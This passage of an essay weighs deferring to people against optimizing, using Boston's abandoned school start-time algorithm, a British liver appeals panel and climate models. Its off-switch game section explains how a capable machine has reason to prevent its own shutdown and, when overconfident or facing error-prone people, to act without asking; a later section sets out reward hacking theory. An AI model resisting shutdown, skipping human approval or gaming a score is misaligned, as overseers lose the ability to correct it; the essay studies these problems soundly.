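Each of Boston's school buses served several schools, so the city's 125 public schools staggered their starts at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73% of secondary students started at or before 8:00, which the American Academy of Pediatrics considers too early for teenagers. A third of elementary students finished after 4:00, and some walked home in the dark. Parents and staff most often wanted a start between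 8:00 and 8:30, but starting every school then would have required far more buses. The law professor Ellen Goodman notes in The Regulatory Review that the city already spent $120 million a year on busing.

After a public consultation, officials settled on aims that few people would oppose: later starts for teenagers, earlier endings for young children, a fairer distribution of the best times, and lower costs. They then held a contest, won by Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* explains how their routing algorithm assigned students to stops, combined the stops into routes, and matched vehicles to routes. The three also built a program that chose start times for all the schools together, because changing one school's times affects which buses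 are free for the others.

The second part of Goodman's essay, The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), repeats a newspaper's estimate that there were 10¹²⁰ possible timetables. The program took about half an hour to find a good one, a job that had taken staff weeks. No computer could check so many timetables one at a time, so the program must have ruled out most of them in bulk. By the district's figures, the result did well on its aims:

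| | Old timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8:00 | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |

WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) gives the figures by race. Under the plan, a black six-year-old would no longer be three times as likely as a white one to start before 8:00, but she would be more likely to start that early than under the old timetable. Black and Latino families gained more clearly when the figures included teenagers. About 54% of the students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with 39% of white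 students before. The plan therefore traded small children's sleep for teenagers' sleep, and families with only small children lost out.

### The protest and the withdrawal

The Boston School Committee, which governs the district, voted on 6 December 2017. According to the local journalist Seth Daniel, it accepted a policy that let the district and the MIT team set new times, and the district announced them the next day. The times would change at 84% of the 125 schools, and by two hours or more at seventeen elementary schools. Some children who had started at 9:30 would start at 7:15.

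A week later, about 200 opponents came to a committee meeting, some with signs that read "Families over algorithms". WGBH reported that Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother, told the committee she already couldn't afford after-school care for her five children. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, also objected, pointing out that parents of colour more often have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours and would struggle with a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55.

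Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new school times on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he admitted to "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The Associated Press (2017) reported that he might still propose new times for later years.

The district kept the new bus routing plan, which eliminated nearly 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, but it gave up as much as $15 million by abandoning the new start times. The MIT team continued to work with the district, according to K-12 Dive. Boston ended up with roughly the division of labour that deferral recommends, with the algorithm cutting the cost of busing under the existing school hours and people deciding whether to change those hours.

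### Was this a failure of deferral?

The protest led officials to abandon the plan months before any child had to get up earlier for it. But the city had asked people for decisions in the wrong order. The School Committee approved a set of aims and let the district and its algorithm turn them into start times, which is the reverse of deferral. The consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, but it had the same defect, because officials learned that parents supported the goal without finding out what they would give up for it. An opinion piece on the Boston Teachers Union website complained that officials had asked parents about later starts for high schools, but not about earlier starts for elementary schools.

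Stopping the plan kept the old timetable, which also settled the trade-off, favouring small children's mornings over teenagers' sleep. The teachers' union welcomed Chang's decision but said it would be difficult news for schools that finished after 4:10 and for the many families who had been happy about later high school starts.

In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joi Ito describes how he changed his mind about the protest. He had co-signed a newspaper article that criticized the plan but blamed the city's political process rather than the algorithm. The MIT researchers then showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, though only about 15% of students in the school system were. Ito now thinks that people would have preferred the new timetable on the whole if they had understood what the algorithm was optimizing for.

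That seems too optimistic. The NAACP objected to what an early finish would do to poor families, and a better explanation of the algorithm wouldn't have changed anyone's working hours. Goodman also thinks a clearer explanation might have helped, but she accepts that too many families may have found the change unacceptable regardless.

Some of the trouble arose because the formula, like the one behind Oregon's first draft, left out something that nearly everyone cared about. Officials had considered "minimizing overall change in the system" as an aim but chose other aims instead. They could have included it, or adopted a limit like the one proposed by Michelle Wu, the city council president, under which no school's start time would move by more than an hour from one year to the next. But as Goodman points out, the old times were unequal, so keeping closer to them would have made the new timetable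 less fair. People who agreed that stability and fairness both mattered would still have had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

They would also have had to decide what counted as fair. Goodman mentions sharing the unpopular early starts equally among groups, sharing the disruption equally, and giving each group the times it needs most. A family that has had a 7:30 start for years might prefer to share the early starts equally, while a mother who cannot change her shifts might prefer that times go to those who need them most. A better algorithm could have produced a timetable for either of them, but not one that was best for both.

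### What asking is worth to a machine

Boston's officials could stop the algorithm by not using its timetable. A more capable machine that acts by itself may be harder to stop, because it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off and so has a reason to prevent that. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

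In their game, a machine is considering an action that is worth *u* to a person, compared with doing nothing. The person knows *u*, while the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. A rational person allows the action if *u* is positive and switches the machine off if *u* is negative. Asking is therefore worth

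E[max(*u*, 0)],

the average of *u* after replacing every negative value with zero.

Suppose *u*, the action's value to the person, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and stopping is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Asking a rational person can never be worse than acting or stopping, because the person will allow the action only if it is beneficial. So a machine whose only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even without a rule against touching it.

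This reason to ask depends on the machine being uncertain about *u*. If it assigns a 99% probability to *u* being +10, acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9. It will then act without asking if the delay or the use of somebody's time reduces the value of asking by more than 0.1. The MIT team knew from surveys that some families in every school would dislike any change, but it was unprepared for how many would object. A machine that was similarly overconfident would assign little value to asking, even though its overconfidence would make asking more important.

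The person may also make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the value of *u*, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

At *e* = 0.25, this is 3.5, still better than acting. At *e* = 0.4, it is 2, the same as acting, and above that the machine does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues similarly found that a machine has less reason to defer as people become less rational. Deferring less makes sense if the machine's probabilities are right, but people want an off switch largely because those probabilities might be wrong.

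### Ruth, Omar and the same switch

The off-switch game has only one person in it. Suppose an action affects two people, Ruth and Omar. For each of them, the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10, and Ruth's value gives no information about Omar's. Both know their own values and answer truthfully.

| Whom the machine asks | Chance that it acts | Ruth's expected value | Omar's expected value |
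|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Ruth | 60% | 6 | 1.2 |
| Omar | 60% | 1.2 | 6 |
| Both, acting only if both say yes | 36% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Both, acting if either says yes | 84% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If the machine asks only Ruth, Omar does worse than he would if it asked nobody. Her answer gives no information about his interests, and four times in ten she stops an action that would probably have helped him. So deferral can harm people the machine doesn't ask, even when the person who decides is honest and never makes a mistake.

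Adding up the two people's values doesn't show whom to ask. The total is 7.2 for every way of asking, because one person's gain cancels the other's loss whenever they disagree. Wanting an even division is a reason to ask both, but it doesn't determine whether one "no" should stop the action. Someone who thinks harming a person is worse than failing to help one would give each of them a veto. But a veto also lets either person block a change the other badly needs, so there is no reason to prefer it if harming and failing to help are equally bad.

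LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains why the off-switch game cannot settle this. In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent, as a patient does to a surgeon. LaCroix treats the game as a study of an agent that lacks information about what its principal wants. Supplying that information doesn't determine who the principals are, which is a separate problem. A machine may therefore serve one principal well and another badly, however much information it has about both.

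LaCroix distinguishes the people who build, sell, regulate or use a system from the people it affects, and expects the most serious conflicts where these groups don't overlap. The first group usually controls the off switch. In Boston, officials had formal authority over a timetable that affected children. Parents spoke for the children, but parents of tired teenagers and parents of tired six-year-olds wanted different things, and the most vocal parents were not typical of the city.

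LaCroix concludes that institutions must decide whose interests count, through means such as public consultation, representation of affected groups and democratic oversight. Institutions are the right place to decide this, but Boston had both a consultation and a governing committee, and the committee approved a policy that lasted 16 days.

### Fifteen appeals a year

Deferring to people seems to work in British liver medicine. A patient normally has to meet national criteria to join the waiting list for a transplant. Since 2011, doctors have been able to appeal for patients who don't meet them, and a National Appeals Panel decides. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote but can't vote on its own appeals, and an appeal needs four votes to succeed. Most ordinary cases take no more than five working days, and centres have to answer within 12 hours if the patient may die very soon.

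Between 2011 and 2020, the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128. It declined 19, and doctors withdrew the other two. One successful appeal concerned a patient with cystic fibrosis who needed a new liver and new lungs. The liver disease was too mild to qualify under the usual severity score, but high pressure in the veins around the liver made it dangerous. Most of the declined appeals were for patients with cancers that were likely to return or had already spread. Of the adults who got a transplant after an appeal, 90% were alive five years later, so the panel does not seem to have been careless with scarce livers.

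The panel's members have an unusual amount in common. They are specialists, with no patients voting among them, and they share criteria that include a better than even chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life. They mostly disagree about whether a particular patient meets those criteria, and Sunstein thinks people handle that kind of disagreement best.

The panel also decides only who may join the list. After that, the ordinary rules apply, including the benefit score. Of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 23 didn't get a transplant, most often because they became too ill while waiting. The doctors who created this form of deferral did not extend it to the most contested choice, how to rank one patient against another.

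### How many questions, and who writes them?

Each year, the panel heard about 15 appeals, while surgeons transplanted nearly 900 livers under the national scheme. If the panel had to approve each of those transplants, it would have about 60 times as many cases, and its members would probably start to accept whatever the score recommended.

A capable optimizer could raise far more questions. If it found 100 health programmes, none of which was better than another on every count, there would be 4,950 pairs to compare. It wouldn't have to ask about every pair, because people could decide once how much of one benefit they would give up for another and let it work out the rest. But that is an abstract question again, and people may answer it without realizing what follows. In Boston, many parents supported later high school starts and only discovered that this meant a 7:15 start at their own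 child's school when they saw the new timetable.

The machine could instead ask people about a few dozen particular cases and infer how they would answer the others. This is probably the most practical form of deferral. But like a judge who reasons by analogy, the machine would have to decide which earlier cases a new one resembles, and this would be especially hard for the unfamiliar options that a wide search turns up.

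LaCroix expects all of this to get harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts them with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has a narrow task and a clear objective. Biologists have little reason to disagree about how a protein should fold, but a system that plans a city's health services would affect the interests of nearly everyone in the city.

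Whoever writes the questions also has considerable power over the answers. Suppose three equally large groups of parents rank three timetables from best to worst. The first group ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If officials hold a vote between Y and Z and put the winner against X, X wins. If they start with X and Z, Y wins, and if they start with X and Y, Z wins. Even if every parent votes sincerely, officials can choose the timetable by choosing the order of the votes.

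An optimizer that searches a million timetables and shows people two has ruled out almost all the options before they choose. People have more control if they can change the weights themselves and see what happens. Ito describes a simulation in the *Boston Globe* that let readers do this with cost, parents' preferences and students' health, but it appeared after the plan had been dropped. Goodman notes that the contest didn't require such a tool, so the winners had no reason to build one. Researchers have since studied a more interactive method in San Francisco, which had to move start times across 133 schools, according to UVA Darden. California legislators had settled part of the trade-off before anyone used an algorithm, by banning high schools from starting before 8:30.

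### Accepting a decision because the procedure was fair

Defenders of deferral can reply that people don't need to agree about the answer if they agree on how to reach it. LaCroix discusses Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's version of this view, in which the people affected by an AI system accept its objectives because an open and fair process produced them. A fair vote could then give the department grounds for choosing programme A over programme B, which answers the fourth step of the argument about optimizers.

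People often accept decisions this way, especially if they can try again next year. Goodman similarly thinks citizens may accept losing under an algorithm if they understand the reasons and have some way to change the result.

LaCroix doubts that a fair process is enough. The objective may still fail to capture what people voted for, and they may be unable to check what the system is doing. Real procedures also give more influence to people with money, expertise and time. Boston had all three problems to some degree. "Equity" became a comparison of percentages, parents couldn't test the algorithm, and a mother of five with no child care would have found it hard to attend 17 community meetings.

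Ito suggests deliberative polling, in which a representative group of residents studies and debates a policy for several days. In Boston, such a group would have been mostly non-white and included people too busy or too satisfied to protest. This would have reduced the advantage of the most vocal residents, but somebody would still have had to choose the group's briefing papers and the options it considered.

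People may also disagree about the procedure for the same reasons that they disagree about the result. A vote limited to current elementary school parents would favour parents of small children, while letting teenagers vote would help teenagers. People can still agree on a procedure, since they accept elections whose rules they would have written differently. They accept the rules more easily if these were set before the dispute, when nobody knew whom they would favour. A developer who invents a voting rule after the machine has found programmes A and B no longer has that advantage.

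The chance to try again is also worth much less to some people than to others. A family that loses a vote on school times can campaign for a better timetable the following year. The liver panel reconsiders a declined appeal only if new information emerges, and the patient may die before the criteria change.

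## Keeping the goal coarse: the climate temperature limit, and partial rankings

People can avoid some votes by leaving disputed choices out of the goal. The health department's coarse goal is a *partial ranking*, because it puts programme C above A and B without ranking A against B. An optimizer that follows a partial ranking acts only where every admissible ranking agrees, so every party would approve of everything it did.

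Governments have pursued a coarse goal for the climate for more than thirty years. In a 1992 United Nations treaty, they set out to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without defining "dangerous". In Paris in 2015, they agreed to keep warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5 °C. An island state that may disappear under the sea, a country worried about its harvests and a diver who loves coral reefs can all support that limit without having to work out how much reefs matter compared with harvests.

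The Paris limit is more specific than "dangerous", so it has some of the advantages Sunstein sees in agreeing on particulars. But it is still coarse, because it only separates acceptable amounts of warming from unacceptable ones. It leaves open how much anyone should pay to end up at 1.6 °C instead of 1.8 °C.

### What an economic model has to specify

Economists who look for the best amount of warming can't leave that open. The American economist William Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics largely for DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. In DICE, the world economy produces goods and carbon dioxide, the carbon dioxide warms the planet, and the warming reduces output. Society can consume its output, invest it or spend it on cutting emissions. A computer searches for the plan with the highest total welfare,

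W = Σ *L*(*t*) × *U*(*c*(*t*)) × *D*(*t*),

where *L* is the population at time *t*, *c* is consumption per person, *U* is the well-being a person gets from that consumption, and *D* is a discount factor that shrinks as *t* gets later. Nordhaus (2018), in *Climate change*, his Nobel lecture, describes this as an optimization problem with an infinite horizon and about 20 equations.

To compare a dollar spent on wind turbines now with a dollar of flood damage later, the model needs a discount rate,

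*r* = ρ + η*g*.

The rate *r* is how much less an extra dollar of consumption counts for each year we wait for it. The first reason is that the model discounts well-being simply because it comes later, at a rate called ρ. At a ρ of 1.5% a year, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts 77% less than ours, and at 0.5% it counts 39% less. Economists faced the same question when they decided whether to discount future years of healthy life.

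The second reason is that people may be richer by then. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *g* is 2% a year, people will be about seven times richer in a century. An extra dollar will then be worth as much as 14 cents today if η is 1, and 6 cents if η is 1.45 (Hänsel, Drupp, Johansson et al., 2020, *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*). A high η gives more weight to poorer people, who in a growing economy are the people alive today.

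In his 2006 review of climate policy for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus's values of 1.5% for ρ and 1.45 for η give about 4.3% if growth is 1.9%. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) gives a similar average rate, 4.2%, for the 2016 version of DICE.

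The difference compounds over time. Damage of $1 million a century from now counts as 1,000,000 / 1.014¹⁰⁰, or about $249,000, at Stern's rate. At 4.3% it counts as about $14,800, so Stern gives it about 17 times as much weight. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Nordhaus used a baseline rate of 5.5% when he responded to Stern in 2007. At that rate, Stern gives the damage more than 50 times as much weight. Nordhaus attributed their different conclusions to the discount rate rather than to any disagreement about climate science or economic modelling.

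Nordhaus chose ρ and η to match the returns people get on their investments. His 2023 paper with Lint Barrage presents this choice as descriptive, and compares it to the work of a marine biologist who studies what whales eat without judging whether it is fair. That is reasonable when economists use DICE to predict what markets will do. But when officials use it to choose a policy, they go beyond description, and today's interest rates determine how much weight they give to people who aren't yet born and had no part in setting those rates.

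### Optimal warming of 3.5 °C, or 1.4 °C

The optimal policy in the 2016 version of Nordhaus's DICE model let the world warm by 3.5 °C by 2100, far above the Paris limit. Kelleher notes in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize* that Nordhaus has also given the optimum as 2.8 °C in a book and 4 °C on a slide in his Nobel lecture. The economist Joseph Stiglitz told The Intercept that Nordhaus's projections were "wildly wrong".

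Hänsel and seven colleagues kept the structure of DICE and updated its components one at a time. They first replaced the part that calculates how emissions warm the planet, which lowered the optimum to just under 3 °C. They then used a newer estimate of the harm, under which 3 °C of warming costs 6.7% of world output instead of 2.1%, and the optimum fell to 2.2 °C. They also assumed lower emissions of other greenhouse gases, limited how fast emissions could fall, and, from 2050 onwards, allowed machines and forests to remove more carbon dioxide than people emit. With all these changes and Nordhaus's discounting, the optimum was 2.0 °C.

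The discount rate came from a survey of 173 experts. The median expert chose a ρ of 0.5% and an η of 1, which gave an optimum of 1.4 °C. Running the model separately for each expert gave a median optimum of 1.8 °C.

Nordhaus has lowered his estimate of optimal warming too. In the published version of *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) put it at 2.6 °C, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies. Since 2016, they had nearly doubled the estimated damage, revised the carbon cycle, and allowed for cuts in greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

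| | Cost of 3 °C of warming | Discounting | Optimal warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 version | 2.1% of output | ρ = 1.5%, η = 1.45 | 3.5 °C |
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3.1% | 4.5% a year at first, then falling | 2.6 °C |
| Hänsel and colleagues | 6.7% | ρ = 1.5%, η = 1.45 | 2.0 °C |
| Hänsel and colleagues | 6.7% | ρ = 0.5%, η = 1 | 1.4 °C |

Discounting had the largest effect of any single update by Hänsel and colleagues, but the other updates together lowered the optimum by 1.5 °C without changing the weight given to future generations. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* likewise reaches the conclusion in its title with the 2013 version of DICE. Much of the gap between Nordhaus and the Paris limit was therefore a disagreement about facts, like the dispute over cancer patients in the British liver score. The damage estimates also depend on values, though,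 because somebody has to decide how much the loss of a reef costs.

Of the 173 experts' views, 76% led to an optimum below 2 °C and 32% to one below 1.5 °C. About a quarter of the experts would therefore choose more warming than the Paris limit allows, so the admissible rankings don't all agree on that limit.

They do agree on a less ambitious goal, cutting emissions faster than current policies do. The social cost of carbon is the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over time, in today's money. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate it at $32 for 2020 with a constant discount rate of 5%, $87 with 3%, and $485 with 1%. They estimate that emitters worldwide pay an average of about $6 per tonne. So people who favor any discount rate in that range could give an optimizer this goal. They would start to disagree about further cuts once it had made the ones worth making at 5%.

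People may also lose less by accepting a common limit than the range of optimal temperatures suggests. In the 2024 model, the best policy adds $120 trillion to the total value of present and future consumption, and the best policy that keeps warming below 2 °C adds $107 trillion. Someone who shares Nordhaus's values would give up only about a tenth of the gain by agreeing to the limit. As in Ruth and Omar's budget with diminishing returns, an option near the best one is almost as good.

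### What the limit leaves open

These calculations assume that every country takes part and faces the same carbon price, but countries have never agreed on how to share the work. Suppose a rich country of 100 million people emits 1,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a poor country of 400 million people emits 800 million. To stay within the limit, they must halve their total to 900 million, and the temperature will be the same however they divide the cuts and the cost. If each halves its own emissions, a person in the rich country can still emit five times as much as a person in the poor one. If everyone gets an equal share, the poor country cuts by 10% and the rich country by 82%. The poor country may add that the rich one caused most of the past warming and should therefore pay for the cuts in both.

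The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own contribution. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that if countries keep their 2030 pledges and continue to tighten them at a similar pace, they will get only a third of the way from current policies to 2 °C. Nordhaus has a simpler explanation for this than the vagueness of the goal. Each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it would rather let others cut emissions, even if everyone agrees on the ideal temperature. The shortfall therefore isn't good evidence that a vague goal failed.

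Researchers also disagree about whether the world may temporarily exceed a temperature limit. Hänsel and colleagues count a path as meeting the 1.5 °C target if warming is back to 1.5 °C by 2100. Barrage and Nordhaus tested a limit that the world may never exceed, and called 1.5 °C infeasible because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. Their model also doesn't let the world remove more carbon dioxide than it emits until after 2120. So a third of the experts' views support a target that Barrage and Nordhaus's model rules out, partly because the two teams interpreted "limit" differently. Allowing warming to exceed the limit temporarily also brings back the argument over discounting, because it lets people emit more now and leaves later generations to pay for removing the carbon.

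Even "pre-industrial" needs interpreting. Barrage and Nordhaus measure warming from 1765, while Hänsel and colleagues measure it from the average for 1850 to 1900, so the same future temperature counts as slightly less warming in their work.

An optimizer told to stay below 2 °C at the lowest cost would have to settle all of these questions. It would also have an exchange rate, just as the health department did when it set minimums. Barrage and Nordhaus point out that a strict limit works like an assumption that damage rises steeply at 2 °C. In the model, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2050 costs $213 under the limit and $125 under the policy that maximizes welfare.

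### Why leaving out detail rarely makes a score safe

A programmer might turn the temperature limit into a score by giving a plan one point if warming stays below 2 °C and no points otherwise. If one plan is certain to lead to 2.1 °C, it scores 0. If another has a 10% chance of 1.9 °C and a 90% chance of 4 °C, its expected score is 0.1, so the optimizer chooses it. By the 2024 damage estimates, the second plan's expected cost is about 5.1% of world output, compared with 1.5% for the first. People who disagree about almost everything else would agree that the second plan is worse.

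Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this kind of failure is very hard to avoid. In reinforcement learning, a system follows a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, and a reward function gives every policy an expected score. The researchers call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises one score and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*.

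Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot gets 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, its points and the owner's values are unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. This is because the kitchen is never worth more to the owner than a room that earns a point. If only the attic earns a point, the robot will prefer cleaning just the attic to cleaning just the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have the two clean rooms.

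The safe version stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected score of 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0. But the owner values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the system may follow any policy, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one is constant, giving every policy the same score, or both rank all policies identically. A constant score gives an optimizer no reason to prefer one policy over another, and an identical ranking preserves everything relevant to the choice.

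The proof is simplest when a system can choose a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Take two reward functions that are unhackable and not constant, with one policy that is best by both and another that is worst by both. Following the best policy with probability λ, and the worst otherwise, gives every level of reward in between, so by each function any third policy is exactly as good as some mixture. If the third policy matched the mixture at λ = 0.4 by the first function and the one at λ = 0.6 by the second, the mixture at 0.5 would be better than it by the first function and worse by the second, which would make the functions hackable. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, which means the functions rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different proof for systems that choose afresh at every step.

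The problem remains even if they consider only good policies, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, because the theorem holds for any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments in every direction. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

The theorem doesn't apply when the system chooses from a finite list of policies. In that case, there is always a reward function that is unhackable with the original, isn't constant, and doesn't rank all the policies exactly as the original does, although it may not be a simpler version of the original. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a guarantee by limiting the list to two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired reward.

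The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One pair of policies is enough to make two functions hackable, even if the loss is tiny or no training process would ever find the policies. They compare this to worrying that a robot might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. So the theorem doesn't predict how often optimizing a simplified goal will do harm, or how much.

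The proof doesn't require either function to be the "true" one, so it applies equally to Ruth's goal and Omar's. Unless they rank everything identically, or one of them doesn't care what happens, they will disagree about some pair of policies once the options are rich enough. This supports the claim that a shared goal hides disagreements, but it doesn't show that an optimizer will run into one that matters.

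### Leaving two options unranked

The theorem is about scores, and a partial ranking isn't a score. A score that omits the difference between A and B treats them as equally good, whereas a partial ranking leaves them unranked. If programme A averted 101 deaths instead of 100, a department that had considered A and B equally good would now have to prefer A. Under the partial ranking, the two would remain unranked, because A would score 505 for someone who thinks a death is as bad as 5 years of disability and 3,030 for someone who thinks it is as bad as 30, while B would still score 1,000 for both.

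A partial ranking also avoids the bad climate gamble. An optimizer that acts only when all admissible rankings agree won't trade a certain 2.1 °C of warming for a 90% chance of 4 °C, because hardly any of them rank the gamble higher.

The simplest version is a unanimity rule, under which the optimizer changes something only if every party prefers the change to the status quo. If ten parties judge independently, and each has an even chance of preferring a random option to the status quo, the chance that all ten prefer it is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. A search through many thousands of options would still be likely to find some that pass.

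| Options searched | Expected number that all ten prefer | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 977 | almost certain |

Optimizing harder can therefore help an agreement as well as strain it. A committee that considers ten proposals will probably find none that everyone likes, and may conclude that its members have irreconcilable values, even though a machine searching through a million proposals would find hundreds that they could all support.

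The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With twenty parties instead of ten, a search of a million options finds, on average, about one that they all prefer. With 195, roughly the number of countries in the climate talks, the chance that all of them prefer a given option is about one in 5 × 10⁵⁸, and no search would help. Most random changes to a working health service are also probably harmful, so each party may prefer only a small share of the options. If each of the ten parties prefers one option in ten, a search of a million has about one chance in 10,000 of finding something they all want.

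Real parties don't judge options independently, which can make it easier or harder to find one that pleases both. If Ruth's and Omar's scores have a correlation of 0.9, about 43% of random options please them both, compared with 25% if the scores are unrelated. But when they divide a fixed budget with linear returns, there is no division that both prefer to the present one.

### Choosing among the 977

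The optimizer can carry out only one of the 977 options. It could first discard any option if all ten parties prefer the same alternative. This would rule out the harmful options, but about 750 would remain if the parties' scores are unrelated. So many remain because at least one party almost always prefers a given option to any one alternative.

*The Specification Trap* argues that a partial ranking only defers the conflict, because a system still has to pick one of the remaining options in order to act. The system can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask people. According to the paper, hidden weights bring back the single scale that the partial ranking was supposed to avoid, an arbitrary choice gives up the claim to follow human values, and people can't answer every question.

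Its objection to arbitrary choice seems too strong. Suppose that each party's scores follow a normal distribution in which the status quo scores 0 and one standard deviation is 1. The optimizer could choose among the 977 options in several ways:

| How the optimizer chooses | Ruth's expected score | Expected score for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Draws lots | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Picks Ruth's favourite | 3.43 | 0.80 |
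| Picks the highest total | about 1.5 | about 1.5 |

If the optimizer draws lots among the options that everyone has approved, everyone gains, and nobody can complain that it took a side. But the option with the highest total score would give each party nearly twice as much. To add up their scores, the parties would have to settle what common scale to use, which is the kind of question they wanted to avoid.

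The unanimity rule also limits what people lose when somebody takes a side. If the optimizer picked Ruth's favourite from the whole million, she would expect 4.86 and the others would expect 0, with some of them much worse off than before. With the rule, she expects 3.43 and the others still gain. People would still disagree about how to divide the benefit, but they may find that easier to live with than a disagreement about who gets hurt.

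### The advantage of liking things as they are

Anyone satisfied with the status quo has little to lose under a unanimity rule. If a change would save nine parties from ruin and cost the tenth a dollar, the tenth can stop it. According to Nordhaus, no majority of countries can legally force the others to share the work of protecting the climate, so in practice each country can refuse to take part. In his 2018 lecture, he described a world with virtually no climate policies and no effective agreement to limit emissions. In the book that Kelleher discusses, he also observes that the optimal warming in his model rises to 4 °C if few countries take part, because those that do have to make more expensive cuts.

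The parties also have to agree on what the status quo is. For a health department, it may be last year's budget. For the climate, it could be today's temperature, emissions or policies, and today's policies lead to 3.6 °C of warming. A country that grows rich by exporting coal would call a coal ban a harm that it may veto. A country losing its coast could reply that the coal is the harm, and that the exporter needs its consent. Someone has to choose among these definitions before an optimizer can keep to the status quo when people disagree.

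Payments can sometimes remove a veto. If a change benefits nine parties enormously, they can give the tenth more than the dollar it would lose. *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation* argues that economists need one discount rate to test whether a policy increases social welfare and another to test whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full. The first rate depends on a view about how to weigh different people's well-being, and the second depends on what money earns over time. Stern and Nordhaus may therefore have been answering somewhat different questions.

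But a policy can leave the winners able to compensate the losers without requiring them to do it. A coal miner who loses his job has no reason to agree because others could afford to pay him. Payment between generations is even harder. People alive in 2126 would gain most from cuts in emissions now, and they can pay us only if we leave them more debt or less capital. They also have no vote, so a unanimity rule among living people would let us all agree to keep the benefits of burning coal and leave them the damage.
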